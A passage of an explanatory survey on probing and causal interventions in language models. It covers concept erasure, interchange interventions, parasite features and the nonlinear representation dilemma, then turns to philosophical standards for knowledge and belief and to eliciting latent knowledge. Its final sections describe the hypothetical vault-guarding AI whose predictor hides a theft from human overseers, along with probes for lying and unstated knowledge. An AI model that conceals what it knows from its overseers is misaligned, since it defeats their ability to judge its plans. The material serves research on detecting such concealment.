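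Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that such methods fail because they protect only against classifiers that are linear in the chosen feature space, while other classifiers can use nonlinear patterns in that space. Obliviator instead trains an encoder to make the activations statistically independent of the property. It measures dependence by checking whether any smooth function of the activations correlates with any smooth function of the property. With suitable kernels, this measure is zero only if the two are independent, in which case no classifier can predict the property from the activations better than by guessing.

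An encoder could achieve independence by erasing everything, so Akbari and colleagues also reward it for preserving other information. They track how much of that information disappears as the deletion proceeds, and report that Obliviator preserves more than earlier methods at every stage. This is useful for training a new classifier that ignores gender, for example, but less suitable for testing an existing model, because the encoder rearranges the activations. The model's later layers were trained on the original arrangement, so they might fail on the new one even if they never used the deleted property.

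### Replacing a value

The other kind of test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, then replaces the part of the base's activation that seems to encode the property with the same part of the source's activation. The model then finishes processing the base input. If it uses the property, its output should be the one expected for the base input with the source's value of that property.

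*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from addition. The base input is 27 + 64, which requires carrying a one, and the source input is 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the model stores the carry separately and researchers replace it with the source's value, the model should answer 81 instead of 91. General damage to the model's activations is unlikely to produce this particular wrong answer, so a replacement can provide more specific evidence than a deletion.

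Replacing a property's value is also easier to interpret than deleting it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) points out that every English subject is either singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to an activation from which the subject's grammatical number has been deleted. Changing singular to plural, however, corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys".

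Canby and colleagues measured how well several methods edit BERT's activations. The task was to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door". They tried to change the number of the subject ("boy") without affecting the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"), and used separately trained probes to check both. Completeness measures how fully the edit changes its target, and selectivity measures how little it changes the other property. (This is not the same as Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

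R = 2CS / (C + S)

The table gives the results for three methods at BERT's final layer.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear deletion (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Linear replacement (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Replacement by gradient through an MLP probe (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it pushes the activation across each classifier's boundary instead of removing the component the classifier uses. FGSM changes the activation until an MLP probe outputs the new value, much like the first edits to Othello-GPT. Nonlinear replacement was the most reliable method in layers 1 to 9, and linear replacement was in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode the relevant properties less linearly in its earlier layers.

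No method was reliable at every layer, and the nonlinear edit's low selectivity at the final layer is a serious problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that if a powerful edit also disturbs other properties, a change in behaviour might be due to the change in the target property or to the changes in the others.

The scores also depend on the probes that check the edits. These probes had not been trained on activations with a property deleted, which may partly explain why deletion scored so badly. An edit might also change the output of both the probe that guided it and the probe that checks it, without changing anything the model reads. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing edits than for proving that any edit changed what the model uses.

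### Edits can create the connection they seem to reveal

Even a successful replacement can be misleading. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarise it. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, (x, y). The first is +1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, but no later layer reads it. The second influences the output but is 0 on every ordinary input.

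Now take a base activation (−1, 0) and a source activation (1, 0), and swap the component along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2:

h′ = (−1, 0) + [(2, 0)·d]·d = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The edit changes y from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Reversing the two inputs makes y −1 and moves the output the other way. The model appears to use the property, but only the edit connects x and y.

Wu and colleagues replied that an edit can move an activation along directions that later layers ignore without being misleading, because a genuine feature may lie partly along such directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond these directions. An edit can link any direction that separates the inputs to any direction that steers the output, even if the model normally uses the two for unrelated purposes. They call the result a parasite feature.

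To demonstrate this, the researchers trained edits to make the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural, although verb number doesn't depend on gender in English. The edits used a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. They strongly affected the language model Pythia-1B, making plural verbs more likely when the researchers swapped in a feminine subject.

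The carry in addition is a more worrying case, because researchers had seriously proposed that models compute it separately. Edits of the same type could control the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted the two dimensions the edits used, the model still solved 98.8% of the problems, down from 99.1%. Deleting two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using those two dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

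They also mapped how the output changed as they moved activations around the two-dimensional plane. For both parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary agreement between singular subjects and singular verbs, the two directions could be lined up. Researchers can use this kind of map to check a suspicious result, at least when the edit involves only a few dimensions.

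### The nonlinear representation dilemma

These edits all used linear maps. A property that only a nonlinear probe can decode has no direction to swap, so researchers first need to translate the activation into coordinates that include the property. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that does this. The interchange intervention then has three steps:

1. Compute φ(h) for the base and source activations.
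2. Replace the coordinates assigned to the property in the base with those from the source.
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation, and let the model continue.

If φ is a rotation, this swaps a linear subspace. Distributed alignment search, by Geiger and colleagues, starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows. It then trains φ so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's after the same swaps. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of held-out swaps for which the outputs match. Researchers usually take a high IIA as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

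Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this evidence becomes worthless if φ can be any invertible function. For any network and any algorithm for its task, there is then an alignment map with perfect IIA, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- The network is input-injective, meaning that different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
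- The network is output-surjective, meaning that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are easy to accept for language models. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights are almost surely input-injective, much as Nikolaou and colleagues did. Output-surjectivity can fail in theory, because a model's final layer may be unable to make some words the most likely choice, but this seems rare in practice.

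In outline, the proof starts from the fact that each input has a unique activation. The coordinates after a swap can therefore identify both the base input and the new value of the property, which together determine what the algorithm would output. Output-surjectivity guarantees that some activation makes the network produce that output, and a sufficiently complicated φ⁻¹ can send the swapped coordinates to this activation. If a swap changes nothing, φ⁻¹ has to return the original activation, but the network still gives the right answer because it solves the task. The map works like a large lookup table, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

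Experiments confirm that such maps can be learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose a name. With a reversible neural network as the nonlinear alignment map, IIA reached 100% on untrained Pythia language models, whose weights were random. The maps also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that had never learned the task.

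Flexible maps can also hide differences between layers. In a small network that compared two pairs of objects, linear maps found the intermediate results easily in the earlier layers but much less well in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps can miss information the network encodes nonlinearly, but with unrestricted maps every network counts as implementing every algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare this with the older, unresolved debate about how complex a probe should be.

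The toy example shows why the problem is the same, without needing a lookup table. Suppose the later layers simply output b and never use a. A researcher believes instead that the network first computes whether the facts agree, g = ab, and then outputs a·g. On ordinary inputs the two accounts give the same answer, because a·ab = b. The researcher chooses the alignment map

φ(a, b) = (a, ab)

and replaces the base's g with the source's. Applying φ⁻¹ leaves a unchanged and sets b to a·g, using the new value of g. The network outputs this b, which is exactly what the researcher's algorithm predicts. IIA is 100%, although the network never compares a with b. The map made the comparison, just as an MLP probe would have done.

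### Ways to make a causal test more convincing

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any alignment map connects them, since the map lets researchers control the output. But they argue that such a map explains little unless it also predicts what the network does on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their maps on names that weren't in the training data, IIA was low. The maps apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to change their order.

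Geiger and colleagues also write that it was strikingly difficult to find the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. This was true for one algorithm in the main experiments, where IIA stayed near 50%, and for the test on new names. But in the other main results, nonlinear maps did very well on held-out examples.

Testing on new inputs rules out lookup tables, but it doesn't rule out maps that compute simple logic. The map from (a, b) to (a, ab) works for every combination of a and b, wherever the facts come from. Random-label controls for probes have the same weakness.

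Researchers can also train the same kind of map on an untrained network. If it reaches 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) there, its success on the trained network is no evidence of what the network learned in training. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while linear maps approached it only once the model was fully trained. Nonlinear maps with one or two layers also improved to 100% during training, so a small nonlinear map can still be informative.

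Sutter, Minder and colleagues think this pattern favours linear representations, but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that linear maps, too, had learned part of the task. An untrained network is also a weak control for parasite features, because a trained model has directions that steer its output in ways that an untrained model's directions may not.

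Another option is to restrict the map before running the test. Restricting it to linear maps is reasonable if there is independent evidence that the property is linear, but a researcher who turned to a nonlinear probe because linear ones failed usually has no such evidence. A better choice is to specify a particular nonlinear code. In BlueDot's puzzle, for example, the hypothesis is that positions near zero on the food axis mean "country". It predicts that moving any text's activation there will make the network report a country. This edit has almost nothing to fit, so the researcher can't tune it to produce the desired result. The edits to the onion code in recurrent networks were persuasive for a similar reason.

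The safest edits don't use the probe. A researcher can change one fact in the prompt, or swap a whole activation between two prompts that differ only in that fact, and check whether the probe's reading and the model's output change together. Swapping a whole activation requires no alignment map, but it also transfers anything else that differs between the prompts.

If the nonlinear probe may be combining simpler facts, the researcher can edit one of those facts instead. In the Canberra example, suppose linear probes can decode both the recalled city and the stated one. The researcher edits the activations along the linear direction for the recalled city, changing it from Canberra to Sydney so that it matches the statement. An MLP probe that compares the two cities will switch from "false" to "true". If the model's later behaviour switches too, its later layers probably compare the cities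 themselves. If only the probe switches, the model either evaluated the statement in an earlier layer or never compared the cities, and repeating the edit at earlier layers can help tell which.

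## What would it take for decoded information to count as knowledge?

An intervention can show that a model uses what a probe reads, but that doesn't settle whether the model knows it. Philosophers and neuroscientists asked similar questions about brains long before language models, and their standards vary widely. Some require only that an internal state carry information. Others require that the information be easy to extract, or that the system use it. The standards for belief are stricter still.

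Three examples bring out the differences:

- Agreement: an activation carries two facts, a and b, and an MLP probe decodes whether they are equal. The network has not compared them at this layer and may never do so.
- Factoring: an activation carries the digits of 8,633, and a probe names the factors, 89 and 97. The model gets the factors wrong when it must answer at once, but finds them when it can write out trial divisions.
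- The botanist: a model learned a botanist's birth year in training. It gives the year when the prompt contains the botanist's name, but not when the prompt only mentions "the discoverer" of a certain orchid.

### Carrying information

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Dretske's definition uses probability. Under suitable background conditions, a state r carries the information that p if and only if

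P(p | r) = 1

Other philosophers require only that r make p more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein connect these theories to probing. If a classifier can nearly always predict from a system's activations alone whether a cat is present, the activations at least carry information about cats.

All three examples meet this standard. Without noise, the activation determines whether a equals b, and the digits of 8,633 determine its factors. The orchid has one discoverer, who has one birth year, so the activation also determines that year, even though the model can't produce it. If carrying information were enough for knowledge, a model would know everything that follows from its prompt, even before it was trained.

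Goldstein and Levinstein don't claim that being able to decode information from a model is enough for the model to know it. They also examine whether internal states cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process such as training. They use Othello-GPT to show why the causal condition matters. A probe might recover the list of moves from the model's activations, learn the rules of the game from its own training, and compute the board state itself. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether these models have beliefs and desires.

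Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that decodable information is strong evidence of what the brain represents. They argue that it fails even for linear decoders. For example, a linear classifier can tell from a scan of the primary visual cortex which way a striped pattern is tilted. This region does represent tilt, but in columns of cells no wider than about one unit of the scan, so the classifier may be relying on something else, such as how the region responds to the edges of the image. Classifiers also decode motion better from this region than from the region MT+, although a much larger share of MT+ cells respond to the direction of motion.

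Some of these problems arise because brain scans are coarse, and they don't affect probes of neural networks, whose activations researchers can read exactly. But the main objection still applies, because a classifier will use any difference that separates its training examples, whether or not the system itself uses it.

### Being easy to extract

Kirsh (1990), in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?*, measures how explicit information is by how much computation a particular creature needs to extract it. In Kirsh's example, the numeral "5" represents five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does. The measure depends on the creature, because someone who has memorised the powers of five can get the number from the root almost as quickly as from the numeral.

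In a neural network, the rest of the network has to extract the information. Agreement is then close to explicit, because two ReLU units can compute it. The factors of 8,633 are much less explicit. A person who tried the primes in order would reach 89 on the 24th attempt, unless they already remembered the answer. With the orchid prompt, the birth year isn't explicit in the activation at all, because it can't be worked out from the question without the stored fact.

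Many neuroscientists use the simpler test of whether a linear decoder can read the information. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* describes linear decoding as a measure of how explicitly a set of neurons encodes a feature. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) explain this test by pointing out that a single neuron can take a weighted sum of its inputs and compare it with a threshold, so it can read linearly decodable information in one step.

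DiCarlo and Cox use the example of recognising a face. The retina sends the brain signals from about a million cells, so each image is a point in a space with about a million dimensions. As a face turns or moves, its point traces out a curved surface. The surfaces for two different faces don't cross, but they are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together, and no flat boundary separates them. The retina has the information, but it is "badly formatted". Later stages of the visual system untangle the surfaces. In the inferotemporal cortex, near the end of this process, linear classifiers can identify an object's category from neural activity less than 300 milliseconds after the image appears.

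DiCarlo and Cox acknowledge that one could instead describe recognition as a single, very complex decoder applied to the retina. They consider this largely a difference in terminology, but prefer to separate the transformation from a simple final readout because this matches how the visual system is built. One can likewise treat an MLP probe's hidden layer as part of the decoder or as one more step of processing, but the model did not perform that step, and this matters for a claim about the model.

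Even fully explicit information may not be knowledge. Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* distinguishes representations in a system from representations for the system. Human vision, for instance, processes much information that a person can never become aware of. Similarly, in the Othello model that Hazineh and colleagues trained, a linear probe could still decode the board from the last layers, even though changing the board representation there no longer affected the model's moves.

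### Being used

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform a task.
3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

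A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher edits the activation so that probes for the property become less certain while probes for other properties barely change. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at a probability of 99%. If the edit removes only the information that the subject is singular, the model should divide its probability between "is" and "are". A switch to "was" would suggest that the edit had changed something else.

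The test for misrepresentation uses the model's mistakes. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activation so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the result supports the explanation.

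Harding uses probes as stand-ins for how later layers might read the activation. Linear probes and the smallest successful probes are natural candidates, but Harding treats both restrictions as open to revision and doesn't settle which probes should count. The criteria therefore don't rule out nonlinear probes.

Harding's criteria do exclude the agreement example, however. No edit can remove the agreement and leave both a and b intact, so the agreement can't pass the test for use at this layer. If a later layer compares the facts and writes the result along a new direction, researchers can edit that result separately, and it may pass there. The factors of 8,633 fail at the early layer for the same reason, since they follow from the digits. The criteria always refer to a particular task, so the botanist's birth year can pass for a task whose prompts give the name and fail for one whose prompts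 mention the orchid.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to a task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets between any two places in the city, not just how they make one particular trip. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it.

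Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. But a driver who consistently holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, and one who uses only highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. The outcome depends on how the driver uses the map as well as on the map's accuracy.

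Misrepresentation therefore can't explain failure on its own, but there is another reason to want the criterion. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that genuine mental representations must be able to be wrong by the system's own standards, and that mutual information doesn't explain how they could be. Suppose the botanist was born in 1843 but the model stored 1851. The model then has something like a false belief, and a good decoder of its beliefs should output 1851. A researcher who scores probes only against the true dates would mark that output wrong.

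Yetman's conditions may be too generous in the other two examples. If later layers compare a and b, the activation before the comparison carries information about whether a and b agree, and it helps cause behaviour that depends on their agreement. Read literally, the conditions then imply that this activation already represents agreement. They would also imply that the digits of 8,633 represent its factors, if the model can reliably find the factors by trial division. Yetman could reply that the model uses information about the digits, not the factors, but would then need a way to tell the two apart, such as Harding's requirement that an edit change one without the other.

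### Behaving like a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating a model's internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a representation that labels a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. A representation can meet each standard to different degrees.

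Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a probe may be detecting a different property, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had originally trained on statements without negations. Even after some training on other negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

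Coherence means that the decoded beliefs fit together logically and survive rephrasing. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same answer as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the decoded beliefs shouldn't treat both options as true or both as false. Coherence isn't enough, since a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

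A nonlinear probe can also supply coherence that the model lacks. Suppose a probe compares three facts, a, b and c, by first decoding the value of each. If it outputs that a equals b and b equals c, it will also output that a equals c, because it uses the same three values each time. The model may never have made any of these comparisons.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein count a network as using two methods if it stores truth along one axis but reverses the direction for some subjects. Suppose that true statements about cities lie at +1 and false ones at −1, and the reverse holds for plants. As in the earlier toy example, a linear probe can't decode truth for both subjects together, but an MLP probe that also reads the subject can. Herrmann and Levinstein allow the meaning of uniformity to change as measurement methods improve,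 so they might accept such a probe. But the network could still store truth in two unconnected ways, in which case only the probe would be uniform.

Use means that the decoded beliefs help determine the output in the way that beliefs should. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, this suggests that it uses the representation as a belief. In general, use is hard to test because the output also depends on what the model is trying to do. Honest and deceptive models both benefit from true beliefs but give different answers.

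In the factoring example, we could test use by asking the model whether 8,633 chairs can be arranged in several equal rows. A model that believes 8,633 has factors should say yes without doing any division. The botanist's birth year only partly meets the standards, because the model's answer changes when we refer to the botanist with a different phrase.

The table compares the accounts.

| Standard | a equals b | Factors of 8,633 | Botanist's birth year |
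|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying information | Yes | Yes | Yes, with either prompt |
| Explicitness (Kirsh) | Nearly explicit | Far from explicit | Explicit only with the name |
| Linear readout | No | No | Only with the name |
| Harding | Not at this layer | Not at this layer | For tasks that give the name |
| Yetman | Arguably, if later layers compare the facts | Arguably, since the model can find them | Doubtful, since recall isn't robust |
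| Herrmann and Levinstein | No, without evidence of use | No, before the division | To a limited degree |

### Knowing something and being able to work it out

Someone who understands division can find the factors of 8,633, but we wouldn't normally say that they know the factors until they have worked them out. Someone who knows the factors can answer the question about the chairs immediately, while someone who doesn't will answer correctly only if they have a reason to do the division and enough time for it.

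A model also has only as many steps to compute each token as it has layers. If it has not compared a and b by an early layer, dozens of later MLPs could still do so. After the last MLP, little more than a linear map remains, so the model will probably produce its next token without making the comparison. An MLP probe could decode agreement equally well at both points, whether or not the model can still compare a and b.

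The botanist example differs because the model can't work out the birth year from the orchid prompt, however long it has. It has the fact but lacks the right cue, like a person who can't remember a name until someone mentions where they met. We often say that such a person knows the name. If we apply the same standard to models, what a model knows is partly in its weights, and a probe on a single activation can miss it. A researcher therefore has to try many prompts to show that a model doesn't know a fact.

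These distinctions matter when a probe appears to reveal information that is missing from the model's output. The omission needs an explanation if the model has already computed the information, but may not need one if the model could compute it but hasn't.

### Does knowledge have to be linearly decodable?

A linearity requirement would exclude agreement and the factors of 8,633 at the early layer, which seems right. The best argument against the requirement is that a model's layers are nonlinear. If a later MLP can read a nonlinear code, the information is available to the model, and a linear probe's failure shows a limitation of the probe. The "country" feature in BlueDot's puzzle is an example.

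This argument shows that linearity doesn't define knowledge. Linear decodability is still good evidence that the rest of the model can easily read a property. But the objections of Ritchie and colleagues show that it isn't sufficient for knowledge, and the country example shows that it isn't necessary.

The argument for requiring a linear decoder is that without some limit on the decoder, a model would count as knowing every function of its input. This is true as long as different prompts produce different activations. Geiger and colleagues compare the equivalent result for interventions to an older philosophical argument, made by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. But the need for a limit doesn't show that the limit should be linearity, since a limit on the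 decoder's size would also prevent it from computing every function.

Limiting the decoder's size won't settle the agreement example, because even a very small decoder can make the comparison. Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit that raises the same difficulty. It decides whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. It checks whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but a decoder can recover this by comparing the circuit's result for the first pair with its final answer.

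Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit in a sense represents whether the second pair matches, because a suitable set of edits can control it as if it did. They also recognise that many people will feel that it doesn't really follow the obvious method. They trace this intuition to the idea that a good explanation should predict what a system does in new situations. A child who succeeds with pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches should also succeed with pairs of arrows, provided that they can tell up from down. If the child fails, they had not learned sameness in general.

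Researchers can apply the same test to a model without deciding in advance how complex its encoding may be. They fit a probe on one set of tasks, edit the property it decodes, and predict how the model's behaviour will change on tasks not used to fit the probe. It is reasonable to say that the model knows the property if the predictions hold across many such tasks and edits to the simpler facts from which the probe could have computed the property don't explain the changes in behaviour equally well. This applies even if no linear probe can decode the property.

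## Do nonlinear probes reveal knowledge that a model does not state?

A model's latent knowledge is what it knows but does not say. To look for it, researchers train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, or correct answers from incorrect ones, then compare its accuracy with that of the model's own output. If the probe is more accurate, it may have found latent knowledge. But it may also have learned to predict the labels in some other way, and a nonlinear probe has more ways to do this than a linear one. The comparison also depends on how well the researchers interpret the model's output.

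### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its standard form in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system follows a given plan, and people approve plans whose forecast looks safe. Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. The forecast would still look safe, although the predictor may represent the theft internally.

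An obvious remedy is to train a reader on the predictor's activations to answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The labels have to come from people, who can label only the cases they can judge. Two very different readers would fit these labels:

- A direct translator outputs what the predictor's activations represent about the diamond.
- A human simulator outputs what a person would say after watching the video.

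Let M(h) be the translator's answer and H(h) the simulator's. Both are functions of the activation h, provided that h contains enough information to determine the video. If the labellers made no mistakes, then for every training example

M(h_i) = H(h_i) = y_i

Both readers have zero error on the labels, so we can't use the labels to choose between them. They disagree only in cases that fool people, which are the cases where people most need help.

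Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose the labellers misjudged 20 of 1,000 training cases. The translator then matches 98% of the labels and the simulator matches all of them, so training for accuracy favours the simulator.

Extra capacity can make the simulator easier to learn. To simulate a person, a reader must compute what the video shows and then what someone would conclude from it. The predictor can forecast videos without computing that conclusion. A linear reader can output the conclusion only if some weighted sum of the activation's entries approximates it. An MLP can compute it from simpler features, much as it can compare a with b in the toy example, and a larger MLP can imitate more of the person's reasoning.

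Keeping the reader small only partly solves the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated readers, but object that the predictor might represent the world in terms so unlike ours that translating its knowledge is more complicated than simulating a human's answers. Language models also learned from text that people wrote, so they probably represent what people tend to believe, and even a linear probe might read popular opinion instead of truth. If the labellers share a common misconception, such a probe fits their labels better than one that tracks what the model represents as true, and held-out examples from the same labellers won't reveal the problem.

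### Negation and the truth subspace

One of the first probes for truth was nonlinear. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained an MLP with three hidden layers on activations from true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Its average accuracy on topics left out of training was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Although the title refers to lying, the models were only processing statements given to them.

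Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that these probes failed on negated statements, with the fall to between 40% and 60% accuracy described earlier. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained such failures in *Truth Is Universal*. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their model of the activation is roughly

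h = μ + τ·g + τ·p·s

where μ depends on the topic, g is a general truth direction, and s is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. Truth therefore takes up a two-dimensional subspace.

In affirmative statements p is always 1, so true and false activations differ along g + s. Suppose a reader trained on such statements uses the weights w = g + s. Its score for a negated statement is

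w·h = w·μ + τ·(g + s)·(g − s) = w·μ + τ·(|g|² − |s|²)

If g and s are equally long, the score doesn't depend on truth. If s is longer, the reader classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Weights for which w·g is 1 and w·s is 0 recover τ for both affirmative and negated statements.

A hidden layer doesn't help a probe trained only on affirmative statements, because g and s always occur together and the labels don't distinguish them. Bürger and colleagues estimated the directions from both affirmative and negated statements, then fitted a linear classifier in a two-dimensional space. It reached about 94% accuracy on factual statements. The more varied training data explains part of this result. But Levinstein and Herrmann had also trained the MLP on some negated statements, and it still did badly on others, so the linear probe's structure probably mattered too.

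### Linear and MLP probes on truth and correctness

Newer studies have compared linear and MLP probes directly. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) used 500 medical exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. They rewrote every question and answer in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They then asked four language models whether each answer was correct and probed the activation at the end of the prompt. They trained the probes on 400 questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles.

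In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) had three models answer questions about short passages in English, Hindi or Hinglish. Singh made the Hinglish text by replacing some of the Hindi words with English ones. Probes predicted whether each answer overlapped enough with a reference answer to count as faithful.

The table also includes the comparison described earlier from *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, although its labels are students' misconceptions and mathematical concepts, not truth. The scores for this comparison are macro-F1, which weights each class equally.

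| Study | Hidden units in the MLP | MLP score minus linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, medical answers | 128 | +0.037 AUROC on average |
| Singh, English | 64 | +0.001 to +0.030 AUROC |
| Singh, Hindi and Hinglish | 64 | −0.194 to +0.006 AUROC |
| *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, misconceptions | 128 | −0.024 to +0.012 macro-F1 |
| *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, concepts | 128 | +0.007 to +0.032 macro-F1 |

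The largest difference was a drop from 0.893 to 0.699, for Mistral on Hinglish. Singh attributes it to overfitting, and the counts support this. Fewer than 1% of Mistral's 2,242 Hinglish answers were faithful, so the MLP had very few examples of that class. The MLP did worse in eight of Singh's 18 comparisons, all in Hindi or Hinglish with Mistral or Qwen, the two models that rarely gave faithful answers in those languages. In English, where both classes were common, the MLP did slightly better every time.

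In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) report a clearer advantage for the MLP. They trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. The MLP was ahead on three of four datasets, with an AUC of 0.922 against 0.834 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. However, each probe's reported AUC equals its accuracy to four decimal places on every dataset. These are different measures, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

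The small gaps between linear and nonlinear probes in these comparisons are evidence that models don't store truth the way BlueDot's small classifier stores "country", which an MLP probe decoded almost perfectly while a linear probe performed at chance.

These results are weaker evidence that there is nothing nonlinear to find. Singh, like Mishra and colleagues, compared the probes at the layer where the linear one did best, but an MLP's advantage might be greatest at an earlier layer, before the network has made the property linear. The medical test sets were also small, with 200 items per condition, and the linear probe's confidence intervals were about 0.12 wide. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the MLP adds nothing meaningful because the two probes' intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions, but they also note that overlapping intervals don't show that two conditions are equal. The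 MLP's average gain of 0.037 isn't obviously negligible, since it is about as large as the linear probe's best lead over asking the model, which was 0.05.

Equal performance by the two probes also doesn't show that either reads the model's beliefs, since both can learn the same shortcut. When Mishra and colleagues moved their linear probe to a second set of medical exam questions, its AUROC fell by 0.21, far more than the MLP's largest gain over the linear probe. The change in question format didn't explain the drop, and they suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers. The probe also tended to reject correct sentences containing a negation, and they leave open whether a two-dimensional truth subspace would fix this.

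### Do activations hold more facts than the model states?

The best-known evidence for unstated knowledge comes from a linear probe. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question q and a scoring method S, they calculate

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all such pairs)

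An external scoring method can use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal one can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

No one can test every external method, so Gekhman and colleagues used three. The first was the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second adjusted this for the answer's length. For the third, P(True), they showed the model a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability that it would respond "True". Their internal method was logistic regression on the activation for the question and answer together.

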